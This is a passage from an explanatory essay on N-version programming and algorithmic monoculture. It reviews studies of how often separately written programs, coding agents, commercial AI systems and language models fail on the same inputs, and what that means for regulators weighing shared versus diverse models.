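Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, the main advocate of N-version programming, and three former students repeatedly attacked the experiment. Avizienis wrote that Knight and Leveson had measured "the quality of their casual programming process and their classroom programmers". The critics thought 200 acceptance tests were too few and the problem was too small. They pointed to a later UCLA experiment, with six programs and stricter rules, that found hardly any identical faults.

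Nearly five years after their first report, Knight and Leveson answered their critics point by point in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The programs that critics had called "casual" failed on 0.07% of inputs, compared with 27% for the programs in an earlier UCLA experiment, although Knight and Leveson conceded that UCLA might have chosen difficult test cases. A participant with more than ten years of professional experience wrote a program that failed on some of the same inputs as the program of a student with none.

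Knight and Leveson's best argument is that the UCLA researchers counted identical faults, when different faults can also make two programs fail on the same input and defeat a vote. They found no evidence that UCLA had tested whether failures coincided more often than chance would predict. The UCLA teams had also worked from a 64-page specification that prescribed the algorithms, so their programs were nearly identical in design. The researchers looked for faults by comparing the programs with one another, which cannot reveal an error that all the programs share.

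A NASA group that included one of the critics, John Kelly, settled the narrow question when it ran the same kind of test on 20 programs from four universities and also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently. The critics' broader claim, that better methods would reduce shared failures, has held up better. In a 2005 experiment, Cai, Lyu and Vouk found far fewer coincident failures when programmers had better training and a stable specification. Knight and Leveson had concluded only that engineers should not calculate the reliability of a safety-critical system as if failures were independent, and had never denied that shared failures could be reduced.

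### The same specification with AI agents

The experiment was hard to repeat partly because programmers are expensive, whereas AI coding agents, which are language models equipped to write, run and correct code, are cheap. In *N-version programming moves the goal posts*, a June 2026 post to a mailing list for safety engineers, Thomas (2026) recalled Knight and Leveson's explanation that people taught in similar ways make the same oversights, and warned that several language models might share weaknesses too.

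Later that month, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) tested this with the original missile specification in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They ran 23 models through five coding agents (Cursor, Claude Code, OpenAI Codex, Gemini and OpenCode) and asked each model to write the program once each in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests, and 27 of those then handled a million inputs without a failure.

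At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, when independence predicts 115. That ratio of under four looks much better than the students' ratio of ten, but one very bad program is largely responsible for it. It failed 10,469 times, more than all the others combined, and a program that fails so often would coincide with others fairly often by luck. This inflates the prediction. Within a single language the excess is much larger:

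| Language | Programs | Joint failures if independent | Actual joint failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 18 | 24 | 419 |
| Rust | 17 | 4.9 | 419 |
| Pascal | 13 | 2.7 | 419 |

A single mistake almost certainly explains why the last column is the same in every row. Two of the launch conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many of the agents calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but if the points form a long, flat triangle, a much smaller circle will contain them.

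Ron and colleagues broke the overlap down by agent and language rather than by individual model. Among programs that failed at least once, 65% of pairs from the same agent failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 55% of pairs from different agents. Their counts imply a similar gap for language, with 63% for same-language pairs and 55% for mixed pairs. Changing the agent or the language therefore reduced the overlap only a little. However, none of the 11 accepted Codex programs failed, while every other agent produced some that did. Programs by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro failed for a different reason, an ambiguity in how the specification defines an angle.

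The shared specification is an obvious possible cause of the shared faults in all such experiments. Shape of Code's *reliability via n version programming* (2026) says that people often raise this possibility, but that its author knew of no published study of it. Ron and colleagues blame weaknesses in the specification for most of the shared faults. That seems right for the angles but doubtful for the circles, where the agents apparently just got the geometry wrong. If the specification is wrong, keeping the teams apart may even do harm. Boeing decided against diverse software for its 777 airliner because isolating the programmers would have restricted their conversations with the system engineers, and those conversations are an important defence against errors in the requirements.

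Three-way voting cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131 in a million.

| Failures per million inputs | Average single program | Average three-way vote | Three-way vote if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight and Leveson: 27 programs by students | 702 | about 40 | about 1 |
| Ron and colleagues: 48 programs by AI agents | 387 | 131 | about 0.3 |

This evidence that N-version programming with coding agents is useful is weaker than it looks, although Ron and colleagues call it the strongest so far. The published counts fit a pattern in which 18 of the 48 programs fail on the same 419 inputs. A panel that includes at least two of the 18 fails on all 419, and any other panel almost never fails. About 31% of the possible panels include two or more of the 18, which would produce the reported average of 131 failures. Most of the improvement came from outvoting one very bad program.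 Without it, the average program fails only 173 times, and if the same pattern holds, voting would reduce that by about a quarter.

Voting did remove the worst outcomes. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, while the worst panel failed 419 times. A buyer who cannot tell good programs from bad ones would value that protection, even though voting does nothing about the circle mistake.

### Two larger studies of AI-written code

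A single specification with one tempting geometrical error could be unrepresentative. For *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (July 2026), Pato Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues gave twelve models 224 programming-contest problems, using five programming languages and three styles of prompt. They discarded programs that failed a few basic tests. Among the rest, 65.9% of pairs failed on the same tests significantly more often than expected by chance. On extreme inputs, such as the largest that a problem allows, the figure was 71.8%.

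"Chance" here means that all tests of the same kind are equally hard. Some are bound to be harder than others, so by Eckhardt and Lee's argument even perfectly isolated programmers would show an excess. Comparing different kinds of pairs is a better way to see what a shared origin adds, and Pato Nogueira and colleagues did this by asking how much of the benefit that independence would bring a three-way vote actually delivers:

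| Programs in the vote | Same | Different |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 27% | 44% |
| Programming language | 37% | 44% |
| Style of prompt | 41% | 44% |

The choice of model therefore matters most, and rewording the prompt has little effect. Some pairings did better than others. GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose failures overlapped least, achieved 59%. But the overall gain from voting was small. The average program passed every test for its problem 88% of the time, compared with 90% for a vote among three programs and 91% for a vote among five.

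No combination beat the best single model. GPT-OSS passed everything 98% of the time on its own, while the best pairing, GPT-OSS with GPT-4.1-mini, did so 97% of the time. A regulator who can identify the best model might therefore lose reliability by mixing in others, at least on tasks like these. This is a serious argument against diversity for its own sake, although average performance is little guide to a rare flaw that the tests missed.

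Pato Nogueira and colleagues also read about 650 faulty programs by hand. For one problem, most of the 34 programs that failed had taken the same shortcut. They judged whether cells on a grid were connected from totals such as the grid's dimensions, without looking at the layout. The 34 programs still failed in 16 different patterns, so a customer who compared only which tests each program failed would have overestimated how different the programs were.

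The twelve models did not include the largest of their time, and the stronger ones shared fewer failures with the others, so later models might share fewer failures on problems like these. But contest problems have precise specifications and one right answer, which leaves little room for the shared misunderstandings that a vague request can cause.

In *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (July 2026), Almeida, Gashi and colleagues directly applied the models of Eckhardt and Lee and of Littlewood and Miller. They compared programs that 14 language models wrote for three contest problems with thousands that people had submitted before AI assistants became common. A pair of programs counted as failing only if both failed. If each program fails once in 10,000 cases and the failures are independent, the pair should fail 10,000 times less often than one program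 alone.

On a problem called 3n+1, at that failure rate, pairs of human programs failed 168 times less often than single programs, and pairs of AI programs failed 3,345 times less often. Mixed pairs, with one human program and one AI program, failed 6,342 times less often. On a second problem, with programs that fail once in 100,000 cases, the improvement was 212 times for human pairs, 119 for AI pairs and 407 for mixed pairs, all far below the 100,000 expected if the programs failed independently. AI pairs did not always do better than human pairs, but mixed pairs did better than both in nearly every comparison.

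Littlewood and Miller's explanation applies here, because people and AI models found different inputs hard. On the 3n+1 problem, about 43% of the human programs failed each of roughly 3,725 of the 5,000 test cases, but only about 2.5% of the programs by commercial models did. In some groups of programs the covariance was negative, so mixed pairs failed together less often than they would have if their failures were independent.

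Almeida and colleagues warn against reading too much into the most extreme results. Pairing human programs with programs from smaller, openly available models produced a 2.9-million-fold improvement at one failure rate, which they call deceptive because the human program was responsible for nearly all of it. At such low failure rates, a single remaining fault can also decide the result. The human programmers also worked without AI help. People who now write code with an AI assistant may well make some of the assistant's mistakes, so today's mixed pairs could be less complementary.

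Using different programming languages helped more here than in the missile experiment, but unevenly. On 3n+1, a pair of AI-written programs, one in C++ and one in Java, failed 44,378 times less often than a single program, at a failure rate where independent failures would give a factor of 20,000. On another problem, AI-written C++ and Java pairs did worse than human-written ones. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, led AI programs to fail in more varied ways but left fewer usable programs. It did not improve the human–AI pairs.

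### Crediting a second model

For the regulator, these experiments suggest that adding a model from another developer would improve reliability, but by far less than multiplying the failure rates would predict. In the two missile experiments, a three-way vote was between three and 18 times as reliable as the average program. If the programs had failed independently, it would have been more than 600 times as reliable. All this evidence comes from fairly short programs, and an AI model that reads X-rays or advises a bank could do better or worse.

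The regulator could measure the improvement directly by running the approved models on the same cases and counting how often they fail together. This works well if joint failures are fairly common, but takes a great deal of testing if they are rare. Littlewood and colleagues calculate that 99% confidence in a failure rate below one in 1,000 requires about 4,600 trials without a failure, and that a rate below one in 10,000 requires about 46,000. If two models each failed once in 1,000 cases and their failures were independent, they would fail together once in a million cases. Confirming that would take about 4.6 million trials on cases that resemble those in actual use.

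## What research on algorithmic monoculture has shown

The drawback of approving a single model discussed so far is that its flaws appear everywhere at once. Researchers studying algorithmic monoculture, mostly in hiring and lending, have found another drawback, which arises even if the shared system never breaks down. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed that two employers can each have good reason to switch to a more accurate shared algorithm, yet both end up hiring worse people than before.

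### Two firms and three candidates

In one model of algorithmic monoculture, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own recruiter or an algorithm available to both firms from the same vendor. The firms hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate on its list who is still available. The recruiters' errors are independent. The algorithm makes fewer errors, but it gives both firms the same ranking if both use it.

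Suppose there are three candidates, worth 2, 1 and 0 to whichever firm hires them. Kleinberg and Raghavan often use the Mallows model, a standard formula for imperfect rankings, in which each pair of candidates in the wrong order makes a ranking less likely by a factor φ. Let φ be 2 for the recruiters and 2.15 for the algorithm. A recruiter then puts the best candidate first 57.1% of the time, and the algorithm does so 59.5% of the time. The average value of a firm's hire is:

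| | Rival uses a recruiter | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses a recruiter | 1.241 | 1.230 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 1.272 | 1.233 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does, so both adopt it. Each then gets 1.233, less than the 1.241 it would have got if each firm had used its own recruiter. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road makes everyone's journey slower.

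When both firms switch from separate recruiters to the shared algorithm, the average value of the first firm's hire rises from 1.429 to 1.466, but the second firm's falls by more, from 1.054 to 1.000. The second firm loses because it takes the runner-up on the shared list instead of getting a fresh opinion of the remaining candidates. A better algorithm would not raise the second firm's average, because in this example the runner-up is the best candidate exactly as often as the worst one. The two hires are worth the most in total, about 2.50, when only one firm uses the algorithm, compared with 2.48 when both use recruiters and 2.47 when both use the algorithm.

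The loss in this example occurs even though nobody attacks the algorithm and conditions do not change. The algorithm is more accurate than either recruiter, so a regulator who tested all three separately would choose it. Kleinberg and Raghavan point out that such a loss could continue at a low level for a long time, because no crisis would draw attention to it.

Their general theorem has two conditions. First, when two equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the top candidate on a list must be worth more on average than the runner-up on the same list. Second, a firm that hires second must do better if its rival's ranking was less accurate. If both hold, for any level of recruiter accuracy some more accurate algorithm produces the paradox. The Mallows model always meets the conditions, but not all other models of error do. In the Plackett–Luce model, sharing a ranking makes no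 difference. In another case, with 15 candidates, the second firm would rather share its rival's ranking than use an equally accurate one of its own.

The effect is also small. In the three-candidate example, it occurs only if the algorithm's φ is between about 2.14 and 2.22, and a more accurate algorithm leaves both firms better off than two recruiters would. Kleinberg and Raghavan describe one case with a loss of about 4% and another, with three firms, in which each firm's average falls from 0.552 to 0.551. The effect is a reason to doubt that the most accurate model is always the best one for everybody to use, but it gives little reason to reject a model that is far better than the alternatives.

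### People whom every system fails

Kleinberg and Raghavan measured what employers lose, while Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, looked at the people being judged. They use "outcome homogenization" to mean that the same individuals get a bad outcome from every decision-maker. They measure it by dividing the rate at which all the systems fail the same person by the rate expected if the systems failed independently. By this measure, the two separately written programs in the example based on Eckhardt and Lee's model would score a little over 8.

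Bommasani and colleagues suspected that shared components raise this ratio, and tested shared training data first. They used 1,000 German credit contracts, a US Census survey of 3.6 million people and a set of law-school records. On each dataset, they trained small models to make different predictions, such as whether someone has a job and whether the same person has health insurance. They compared models that all learned from the same people's records with models that each learned from a separate random sample.

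Models trained on the same records generally failed the same people more often than models trained separately, though not at every sample size. Error rates were almost identical in the two arrangements, so a regulator who looked only at accuracy could not have told them apart. Checking by race would not have helped much either, because in the census data the ratio for racial groups was close to 1, even though some individuals fared badly with every model.

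The evidence on foundation models, which are general-purpose models that developers adapt to many tasks, was mixed. In one experiment, models judged from photographs of celebrities whether the person was wearing earrings or a necklace. Models trained from scratch failed on the same people most often, although the researchers had expected this of models built on a shared foundation model, CLIP. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that CLIP's much broader training kept the models built on it from learning quirks of the celebrity photographs.

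With text, the results were closer to what was expected. The most homogeneous models left the foundation model, RoBERTa, unchanged and only added a simple classifier. But a method that altered less than 0.1% of RoBERTa's parameters produced about the same homogenization as retraining all of them, so how much models have in common doesn't reliably predict how often they fail together. The models were also fairly small and did different tasks, so the results are weak evidence of what would happen if twenty companies adapted one of today's models to the same task.

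Some similarities may be superficial. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (2026) found that AI assistants were standardising the style of code in Kaggle data-science contests, down to the arbitrary number 42 used to start a random-number generator, but that approaches to the problems stayed diverse. It adds that uniformity can be acceptable in ordinary conditions and still increase exposure to a shared blind spot.

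Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023), in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, moved from laboratory models to commercial ones. They used an existing audit of systems from Google, Microsoft, Amazon and other companies, with three competing systems for each task and eleven datasets. On all eleven, the three systems failed together more often than independence would predict. These are five of them:

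| Task (dataset) | Error rates of the three systems | All three wrong if independent | All three actually wrong | Share of the best system's errors that both others repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken digits (DIGIT) | 21.7%, 25.9%, 47.2% | 2.7% | 12.9% | 59% |
| Spoken commands (FLUENT) | 1.9%, 2.5%, 8.1% | 0.004% | 1.0% | 53% |
| Facial emotion (AFNET) | 27.7%, 31.7%, 35.9% | 3.2% | 17.8% | 64% |
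| Sentiment (WAIMAI) | 11.0%, 15.1%, 18.1% | 0.3% | 6.5% | 59% |
| Sentiment (IMDB) | 13.6%, 21.9%, 48.4% | 1.4% | 4.3% | 32% |

The ratio of actual to expected joint failures is about 3 for IMDB and more than 200 for FLUENT, but that is largely because the FLUENT systems are so accurate that independence predicts almost no joint failures. The last column is easier to interpret. Someone whom the best system misunderstood could try both of its competitors and would still fail about half the time. (On IMDB the worst system was barely better than a coin toss, which made its errors more independent but did not make it more useful.)

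The systems improved over the three years of the audit, but mostly on cases that their competitors already got right. On average, only 10% of a system's improvements were on cases that both competitors got wrong, although these made up 27% of the cases where it could have improved. Amazon's system for WAIMAI became more accurate between 2020 and 2021, and fixed 78 of the cases that all three systems had failed. But it also began to fail 78 other cases that both competitors were already failing, so the number of cases that all three systems got wrong did not change.

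None of this proves that shared components were responsible. Toups told Stanford HAI, in *When AI Systems Systemically Fail* (2023), that the researchers knew nothing about the data or models behind the commercial systems. People's results can also be homogeneous. On 656 photographs of skin lesions, two board-certified dermatologists agreed in their successes and failures even more than two AI models did. Unlike the dermatologists, however, the models showed a disparity by skin tone. For the darkest skin, both models failed together 8.2 percentage points more often than would be expected if their failures were independent, and for the lightest skin, 1.5 points less often.

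Some cases may also be hard, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model. Toups and colleagues chose not to correct for this, and they could easily read some of the faces that all three systems got wrong. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, corrected for difficulty when they compared 72 language models on multiple-choice questions. Much of the apparent excess agreement disappeared, and some became slightly negative.

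But the researchers had to estimate how hard each question was from the models' own answers. When they used only OpenAI's models, the models seemed hardly correlated, because the method counted any question they all got wrong as hard. The similarity appeared only when the comparison included other companies' models. Whether a case is hard or the models share a blind spot makes no difference to a patient they all misdiagnose, but it should matter to a regulator. Approving a different design might help with a blind spot of current designs, but not with a case that is hard for every possible design.

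### The same number of people without jobs

Creel, a philosopher who co-wrote both of the Stanford studies, and several co-authors have argued that monoculture is unfair because it can shut people out of a whole area of life. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2023), which Creel co-wrote, describes an imaginary society in which a single test at the age of sixteen decides who becomes a warrior, and only warriors live well. Even if the test is fair and every child has the same training, a child with other talents can reasonably complain that there is only one way to succeed. Any flaw in the test also matters far more than it would if there were several tests. An algorithm that every employer uses could become a similar bottleneck.

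Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, reply that monoculture does not reduce the number of jobs. (Raghavan also helped develop the hiring model.) If a firm's first choice is already taken, it hires someone further down the list, so rejection by one employer does not mean rejection by all, even if they share a list. In the three-candidate example, exactly one person goes without a job whatever the firms do, but sharing the algorithm affects who that is. The best candidate goes without a job 12.9% of the time if both firms use the algorithm and 11.6% if both use recruiters.

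In an example from Toups and colleagues, three companies consider ten excellent candidates, and each wrongly rejects two. If all three reject the same two, those two get no job, but if each company rejects a different pair, everyone gets an offer. However, everyone can be employed only if there are at least ten jobs. If there are eight, two people will be unemployed in either case.

Hedden and Raghavan make a similar point about groups. Suppose 100 people apply for 90 jobs, and ten of the applicants belong to a minority. A shared algorithm could exclude the whole minority by ranking it at the bottom. Ninety different algorithms are much less likely to all do so, but they could still exclude the minority without ranking it last, because even a candidate whom every algorithm ranks second may get no job if each firm prefers somebody different. If nothing is known about the algorithms' biases,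 the minority is as likely to miss out entirely when firms share an algorithm as when they use different ones. If every available algorithm is extremely biased against one group or another, sharing one is worse.

A single algorithm also makes discrimination easier to find, because hiring outcomes follow directly from its ranking. With many algorithms, outcomes depend on how the rankings interact and on which firm hires first. This advantage carries over to AI safety, because a regulator with a fixed budget for trials can test one model more thoroughly than ten.

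In an unpublished manuscript that Hedden and Raghavan discuss, Creel also argues that people whom every firm's software screens out never get human consideration, and that they could reasonably object to such a system if there were an easy alternative, such as adding some randomness. Hedden and Raghavan reply by comparing these people to a sports team that misses the playoffs but had a chance of winning the championship when the season began. This seems right if the algorithm responds to things that applicants can change, such as their qualifications. It is less convincing for someone whose accent or medical history the software misreads, because that person has the same disadvantage in every application. Hedden and Raghavan doubt that several algorithms would treat such a person any better over time, but acknowledge that their case is theoretical and ask for evidence from real shifts towards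 or away from monoculture.

### Whether the hiring results apply to safety

The fixed-jobs reply works because jobs are limited and nobody can take two. Hedden and Raghavan recognise that these conditions do not hold everywhere. For example, every film festival can give its acting prize to the same person, so identical juries would leave more actors without a prize. They leave medicine and criminal justice to future research.

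Using the same model for both readings of a scan can raise the total harm, not just move it from one patient to another. Suppose 1,000 patients have a tumour, each gets two readings, and each reading has a 1% chance of missing it. If the same model does both readings and repeats its errors, about ten patients go undiagnosed, whereas two models that never miss the same tumour would leave nobody undiagnosed.

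This does not happen every time institutions share a model. If each patient gets only one reading, about ten tumours go unnoticed whether the hospitals use one model or several equally accurate ones. Sharing then increases the total only if failures do more harm when they coincide. Suppose two hospitals each lose their AI system on 1% of days, either can take the other's emergency patients, and ten patients come to harm on any day when both systems are down. If the hospitals share a system, this happens on 1% of days and harms about 37 patients a year. If their systems fail independently, it harms about one patient every three years. Each hospital has the same number of outages in both cases, but with independent systems it can usually send its patients to the other hospital.

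A regulator could therefore ask, for each use of AI, whether another system would normally catch the error or take over the work. Where one would, the fixed-jobs reply fails and shared flaws do a lot of damage. Otherwise, sharing mainly makes bad years worse and good years better, which may still matter a great deal if one bad year could do irreversible harm.

Kleinberg and Raghavan's paradox does not apply to X-rays either, for the same reason. The second firm in their model suffers because the first has already taken the best candidate, but one hospital's correct diagnosis does not prevent another hospital from making one. If each patient gets only one reading, the more accurate model is better for everyone, whether or not hospitals share it. Two recruiters did well together because two independent opinions contain more information than one opinion used twice, and this also applies to X-rays.

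Hedden and Raghavan accept this argument. In their simulations, firms chose among 1,000 candidates whose true value they could only estimate. Firms with independent estimates hired better people than firms that shared one equally accurate estimate. Firms that shared a score combining all the estimates did slightly better still. Hedden and Raghavan warn that real opinions are never fully independent. The experiments with separately written programs suggest that this lack of independence is a serious limitation for AI.

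Hedden and Raghavan think the most compelling objection to monoculture is that it can prevent people from learning. Suppose that 1,000 people take turns choosing between two options, and each picks the one that has worked better so far. If the better option happens to do badly early on, people stop choosing it and never discover their mistake. If they are split into groups that cannot see each other's results, it is more likely that at least one group will keep using it. Hedden and Raghavan prove that, over a long enough period, the separate groups taken together identify the better option more often than a single group does.

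This seems to apply to medicine at least as well as to hiring. If every hospital follows one model, and that model stops recommending a drug after a few bad results, nobody will collect the evidence that the drug works. In hiring, limited places force some firms to try candidates lower on the list, though independent firms still did better when Hedden and Raghavan simulated 200 rounds of hiring. Nothing similar forces a hospital to try the model's second choice. But large online platforms deliberately test options that look worse, and a regulator could require a single approved model to do the same. The benefit of separate groups also depends on someone eventually comparing their results, and some patients will get the worse treatment in the meantime.

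Hedden and Raghavan also expect competition to limit uniformity. Drug companies that all used the same algorithm to choose compounds would still not all pursue the top one, because only one company could patent it. But competition may do less to diversify AI systems than people. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026), a study of freight markets, cites an experiment by Ballestero and colleagues in which language models remained similar even in games that rewarded them for being different, whereas human players diverged. The freight study's own simulation was more encouraging. Its AI agents began in extreme agreement, but whether this lasted depended on how prices, capacity and ratings responded.

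Those responses need someone to see an advantage in being different and profit from it. A drug company can patent a compound that its rivals ignored, but a hospital gains very little by choosing a model whose rare failures happen on different days from its neighbour's, because most of the benefit goes to the neighbour's patients. Competition is therefore likely to produce less diversity than a regulator would want for safety, even if it produces enough for drug research.

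### What retraining can correct

A regulator might hope to keep the advantages of one well-tested method by having several companies train their own models with it. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) found in *Monoculture Robust Learning* that when everyone uses the same data, the possible reduction in joint failures depends on where the errors come from.

Some errors come from chance in training, such as the random numbers a model starts with. For example, if 5% of training runs on a dataset produce a model that misreads a particular X-ray, and three companies each do their own run, there is about a 1 in 8,000 chance that all three models will misread it. Cohen and colleagues prove that repeated training on the same data reliably reduces joint failure if the method is fairly accurate on the case in question and gives consistent predictions when the dataset changes and the random numbers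 stay the same. But methods that guarantee such consistency need a lot of data, so Cohen and colleagues think it is usually more practical to give each model its own share of the data.

Other errors occur because the data do not include the relevant case. If a disease appears in one X-ray in 10,000, a dataset of 10,000 X-rays has a 37% chance of containing no example of it. If five companies train on a dataset with no example, all five models will have been trained without one, and repeating the training will not change this. Cohen and colleagues write that redundancy in such cases "provides false security unless backed by genuinely independent data streams."

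If each company instead collects its own 10,000 X-rays, the chance that all five datasets lack the disease is 0.7%. Training every model on all 50,000 X-rays gives the same 0.7%, and makes each model much more likely to have examples of the disease in its training data. In this example, the benefit comes from having more data rather than from keeping the datasets separate. Cohen and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, reducing the risk requires more data. Here, each tenfold reduction takes about 23,000 more X-rays. But the calculation assumes that all the X-rays come from the same population. If the disease is common only in a region that none of the companies serves, collecting more X-rays from the same hospitals will help very little.

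Cohen and colleagues note that when several products inherit a blind spot from one base model, developers generally cannot repair it by repeating only their own part of the training.

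## How closely the errors of current AI models coincide

One Hugging Face leaderboard alone listed more than 2,000 AI models when Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) published *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. Safety, however, depends on how many of these models fail in different cases. Researchers have estimated this from exam questions, forecasts and tests in which models judge other models' answers. By the simplest measure, half a dozen leading models are equivalent to about two independent ones. Some of the overlap in errors comes from questions that are hard for any system, and researchers disagree about how much.

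### The same wrong answer

Kim and colleagues compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions from Helm, a leaderboard run by Stanford. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Each question had three wrong options, so random picks among them would have matched a third of the time. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, pairs drawn from 349 models matched in 42.3% of cases where both were wrong, compared with 12.7% expected by chance.

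Even unconnected test-takers would match more often than random picking predicts, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. If one wrong option attracts three quarters of the wrong answers and the other two split the rest evenly, two such test-takers will match 59% of the time when both are wrong. The 60% figure could therefore mean only that the models chose the same tempting options, which people may choose too.

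As with the hybrid corn of 1970, brand names were a poor guide to how alike the models were. On Helm, the wrong answers of two models from the same company matched only about 2 percentage points more often than those of other pairs, after allowing for accuracy. Accuracy made a much bigger difference. When two models were each one standard deviation more accurate than average, their wrong answers matched about 13 points more often, whichever companies made them. One of Google's models and one from a company called Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two.

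### Chance-adjusted agreement

Two models that are nearly always right will nearly always agree, so a measure of similarity has to allow for accuracy. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, proposed one called chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement, or CAPA:

CAPA = (actual agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For example, suppose two models answer 100 questions with four options each, and each gets 80 right. If they were independent, both would be right on 64 questions and both wrong on 4, and they would match on about 1.3 of those 4. Chance agreement is therefore 65.3%. Now suppose that they are actually both right on 70 questions and both wrong on 10, and that they give the same wrong answer to 6 of the 10. Their actual agreement is 76%, and CAPA is (0.760 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or 0.31. A score of zero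 means that the models agree no more than independent models of the same accuracy would, and a score of one means that they always agree. (The full version uses the probability that a model gives to each option, not just its first choice.)

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. The more accurate the models were, the more similar their mistakes. This similarity affects the use of one AI model to check another, because models gave higher marks to those whose mistakes resembled their own. For example, a large Qwen model marked a small Qwen model's answers correct 71% of the time, but a more capable Llama model's answers correct only 67% of the time.

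### Hard questions or shared defects

Two models with nothing in common could also have a CAPA of 0.31. Suppose that 60 of the 100 questions are so easy that every model gets them right, and that every model has an independent 50% chance on each of the other 40. Each model then scores 80, and any two of them are both right on 70 questions and both wrong on 10, exactly as before. If one tempting option again attracts three quarters of the wrong answers, CAPA is 0.31. Eckhardt and Lee described this effect for separately written programs.

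A model with a different design may correct errors caused by a shared defect, but not errors on cases that are hard for every design. If an X-ray is too blurred to read, for example, doctors need a better image or a different test.

In *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?*, Zinner (August 2026) tried to separate the overlap in errors due to question difficulty from the overlap due to shared defects. Across 395 models and 27,842 questions, the median CAPA was 0.498. Zinner then fitted a statistical model from educational testing, which estimates each AI system's ability, each question's difficulty, and how sharply each question separates strong systems from weak ones. These estimates predict how likely each system is to answer each question correctly, and the residual is the gap between that prediction and the actual result. The median correlation between two systems' residuals was −0.018.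 Zinner concluded that most of the overlap was consistent with shared difficulty.

There are several reasons to be cautious about this. Zinner published the work on the website Future Shock, and others cannot repeat the whole analysis from the released data. Only about 4% of possible model pairs had answered enough of the same questions to compare. Also, 0.498 and −0.018 are different statistics, so the difference between them does not measure how much of the overlap is due to difficulty.

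A more basic problem is that the adjustment counts a blind spot shared by all the models as question difficulty. The fit normally sets each question's difficulty so that the predicted number of correct answers matches the actual number. The residuals on each question then roughly cancel out, so the average correlation between models has to be close to zero, even if they share blind spots. The academic study by Jo and colleagues made the same kind of adjustment and has the same problem.

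Jo and colleagues also proved that a flexible enough account of difficulty and ability can explain away any correlation. The average correlation left after adjusting for them therefore reveals little, but it is still useful to see which models remain similar. In their data from Hugging Face, 451 models formed two clusters that seemed to reflect who had built them and from what, rather than which subjects they were good at. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (2026) also adjusted for difficulty and found that the two most similar of 276 pairs were one of Phi models and one of Llama models. Zinner, by contrast, found that models that failed together hardly ever grouped by developer.

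A better test would measure difficulty without using the models' own answers. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) came close, using 1,000 pairs of sentences, each labelled by 100 people. The task was to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither, and Kohli treated disagreement among the people as a sign of difficulty. The errors of nine models from seven developers had an average correlation of 0.39. When Kohli shuffled each model's errors among questions of similar difficulty, which removes everything the models share except difficulty, the correlation fell to 0.06. Even on questions where at least 80% of the people agreed, the models' errors had a correlation of about 0.3.

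This is the best evidence that hard questions are not the only reason current models make the same errors, but it is not conclusive. Kohli divided the questions into only three levels of difficulty, and the questions people disagree on may not be the ones that are hard for an AI model. The models also called too many sentence pairs contradictions. This could be a shared defect, or the models may have used a different definition of "contradiction" from the people who labelled the pairs.

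### How many independent models there are

A formula from survey statistics converts the average correlation ρ among n models into an equivalent number of independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For Kohli's nine models this gives 2.2. Adding more models with the same correlation could never raise it above 1/ρ, which is about 2.6.

In September 2026, *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim) applied the formula to more recent models, including GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. Each model judged which of two answers was better in 400 cases. The table compares the results with those of two other papers. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) covers rough numerical estimates by small models, and *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) covers forecasts by copies of a single model.

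| Models | Average error correlation | Equivalent independent models |
|---|---|---|
| Kohli: nine models from seven developers | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues: five small open models | 0.20 | 2.8 |
| Hossain and colleagues: three Gemini models | 0.42 | 1.6 |
| Hossain and colleagues: GPT, Claude and Grok | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Hossain and colleagues: six leading and five small models | 0.19 | 3.8 |
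| Small models making estimates, if 30 gave one each | 0.59 | 1.7 |
| Ten copies of one model making forecasts | 0.68 | 1.4 |

The tasks differ, so small differences between rows from different studies mean little. But three leading models from three companies provided no more independence in one test than ten copies of a single model did in another. In Hossain and colleagues' data, the errors of leading models from different companies were about as correlated (0.42) as the errors of Google's models were with one another (0.40). A regulator who licensed one model from each company would gain little more independence than one who licensed several from Google, at least for this kind of task.

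Hossain and colleagues also adjusted for difficulty, using the small open models to measure it. The average correlation among the six leading models hardly changed, from 0.465 to 0.467, and on a second dataset it fell from 0.42 to 0.38. Measuring difficulty this way avoids the circularity in Zinner's method, but what is hard for small models may not reliably predict what is hard for much stronger ones.

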